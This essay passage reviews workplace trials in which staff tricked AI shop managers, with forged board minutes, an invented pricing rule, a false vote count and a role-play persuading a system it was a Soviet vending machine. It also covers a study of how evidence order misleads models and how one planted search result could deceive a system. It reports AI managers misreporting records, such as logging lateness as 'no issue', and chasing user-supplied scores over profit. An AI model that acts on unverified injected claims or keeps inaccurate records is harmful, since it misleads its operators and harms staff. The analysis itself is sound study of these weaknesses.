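Staff in two workplace trials have tried to mislead AI managers for fun, so the trials are a rough test of how such systems handle what people tell them. In Anthropic's Project Vend, the AI shopkeeper Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported vote count. The same employee then proposed that the chief executive be called "Big Mihir", after a colleague, instead of "Big Dawg". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. The people running the project had to take back control.

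Another employee reported seeing several people take items without paying. Claudius could not look at the fridge, so it asked what was missing in order to demand payment from the thieves, although it did not know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer, which would have made its only witness to the thefts its main source on whether they had stopped.

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 during this phase. Anthropic found that it handled honest business much better than it had with Sonnet 3.7, but that staff who set out to trick it could still do so easily.

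In November 2025 a reporter at The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop for three weeks. The machine had no sensors or locks, so she stocked it and logged its contents herself, and Claudius had to rely on what people told it. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 and at first kept to its rules. After nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, one of them persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it cut every price to zero.

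Anthropic then supplied a version built on Sonnet 4.5, with an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise it. For a while the two refused discounts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a mission that included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the message on to Cash. After the two discussed it, Cash accepted it, and everything became free again.

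Cash heard about the board's decision from Claudius, which had heard about it from the forger, so both AI managers were relying on one human source. The papers were consistent with one another, but one person had made them all, and the newspaper describes no attempt by either system to check them with Andon Labs, the start-up that had set up the business.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. Both explanations are plausible, and under either, a different set-up might produce better results. But the journalists were amateurs at deception and risked nothing if Claudius caught them.

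In a smaller example from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), a customer asked one of the company's vending systems to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message. The system then seemed to concentrate on improving these scores instead of its profits. The customer had in effect supplied its measure of success, and an operative could do the same to a sponsor by telling it how to judge his work.

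### A manager with cameras

Andon Labs gave an AI manager much better information in 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The manager, Luna, received $100,000, a company card and internet access, and was supposed to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employed. It could watch the shop through security cameras and see when employees clocked in. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, Luna asked the staff or its "Board" for help with physical tasks.

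Luna still made mistakes that somebody standing in the shop would probably have avoided. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, apparently after making a mistake in a website's location menu.

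Andon Labs had similar trouble with Mona, an AI manager at its café in Stockholm. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff corrected the mistake about the stove, but an employee working for a rival could have said nothing.

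Luna's best-known failure came instead from losing track of a handbook it had written. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone, but Luna excused the lateness. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals.

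Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the logs that Andon Labs published. When the employee said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between ten and eleven. The employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna had found an innocent explanation for a warning sign, as SOE did with its missing security checks, although this sign was plain misconduct and needed no interpretation.

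Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, since no earlier formal step was on file. The company then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. According to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays reporting by Time, a manager also asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

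The clock-in times were accurate and Luna could read them, so a lack of ground truth can't explain the delay. Luna had no habit of comparing them with its own rules. Its change of recommendation is a little worrying too, because although it went back through the record, it also relied on Andon Labs's account of conversations that were missing from its file. Andon Labs was presumably telling the truth, but someone who wanted to get rid of an honest employee could have made the same claim and asked the same question.

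The cameras did help on another occasion. The same employee messaged that they were leaving the shop during a shift, and Luna ordered them to come back. Luna then recorded that the front-door camera showed the shop empty with the door open, which gave it a view of the scene that didn't depend on the employee's word. But the employee had already said they were leaving, so the camera exposed no lie, and nobody was trying to control what it showed.

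### Whether newer models do better

The Next Web says Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs said in a statement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Andon Labs replayed the decision on seven leading models and said that most would have done the same. The replay shows how models respond once someone has pointed out the problem, but not whether any of them would have noticed it sooner.

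A later generation of model was no stricter. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an incident in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, sent nothing more and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue", even though it had both the promised and actual times, which differed by an hour. An operative is unlikely to provide a much clearer contradiction.

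A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor. A post collected by Backlist notes that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, and that one of Opus 4.8's weaknesses was dealing with adversarial agents. These agents are other AI systems, not people, but their aim is much the same.

All this is weak evidence about an AI sponsor. Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. Luna may also have been lenient more because it was trained to be pleasant than because it failed to see what was happening. Petersson told Time that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless. A more ruthless model might have punished the lateness in the first week, but it would be no better at recognising a forged document.

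### The order in which evidence arrives

Someone can shape what a system believes by forging documents, or just by changing the order in which it sees them. Xiao and Yu tested how order affects ten models, using up to 200 sets of invented documents per model. A search returned three results, one supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. The researchers swapped the positions of the two that disagreed and changed nothing else. The model could make three tool calls in total, counting both searches and documents opened.

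In a separate version, the models did not search but received the full text of all five relevant documents, again with either a correct or a misleading one first. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model answered wrongly when the misleading document came first, and how often it declined to choose an answer while searching.

| Model | Effect while searching (points) | Effect with all evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose while searching |
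|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 (uncertain) | 0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0 | 89% |

Order had a detectable effect, of 7.6 to 66 points, on nine of the ten models while they were searching. So many of Fable 5's responses were missing that even the direction of the effect on it is uncertain. When the models received all the evidence at once, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. GLM-5's small effect while searching is only weak reassurance, because the model declined to choose in 89% of trials and so had few chances to be wrong. If a sponsor could wait, though, declining to choose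 might be its best response to two documents that disagree.

Opus 5 answered wrongly only when it didn't open the correct document, but some other models read it and still answered wrongly. When the misleading document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct one in 193 trials and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 181 trials and gave the wrong answer in 66%.

Sol's result is surprising because, in the test with wrong hints, it never settled on the suggested name once it had opened an opposing document. The difference may be due to the number of tool calls, since Sol had eight in that test and only three here. With one document on each side and little chance to look further, a model may have had nothing better than position to judge by. Position doesn't indicate reliability here, but a model might have learned to treat it as if it did, because ordinary search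 engines try to put better pages higher.

Comparing the two versions doesn't prove that searching itself causes the problem. Models that received everything had five full documents, while a model that used one call to search could open only two. The models with five may have resisted the effect of order only because they had more evidence. Xiao and Yu accept that the two versions were not equally difficult. They also arranged the remaining documents separately for each order, so more than the first position changed.

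A sponsor would probably be helped by reading every relevant document before forming an opinion of an operative. But no real search returns everything, and the sponsor would seldom know how many relevant documents existed. Authorities who wanted to mislead it might therefore not need to remove the records that exposed the operative as theirs. They could publish one misleading page and get it to the top of the search results.
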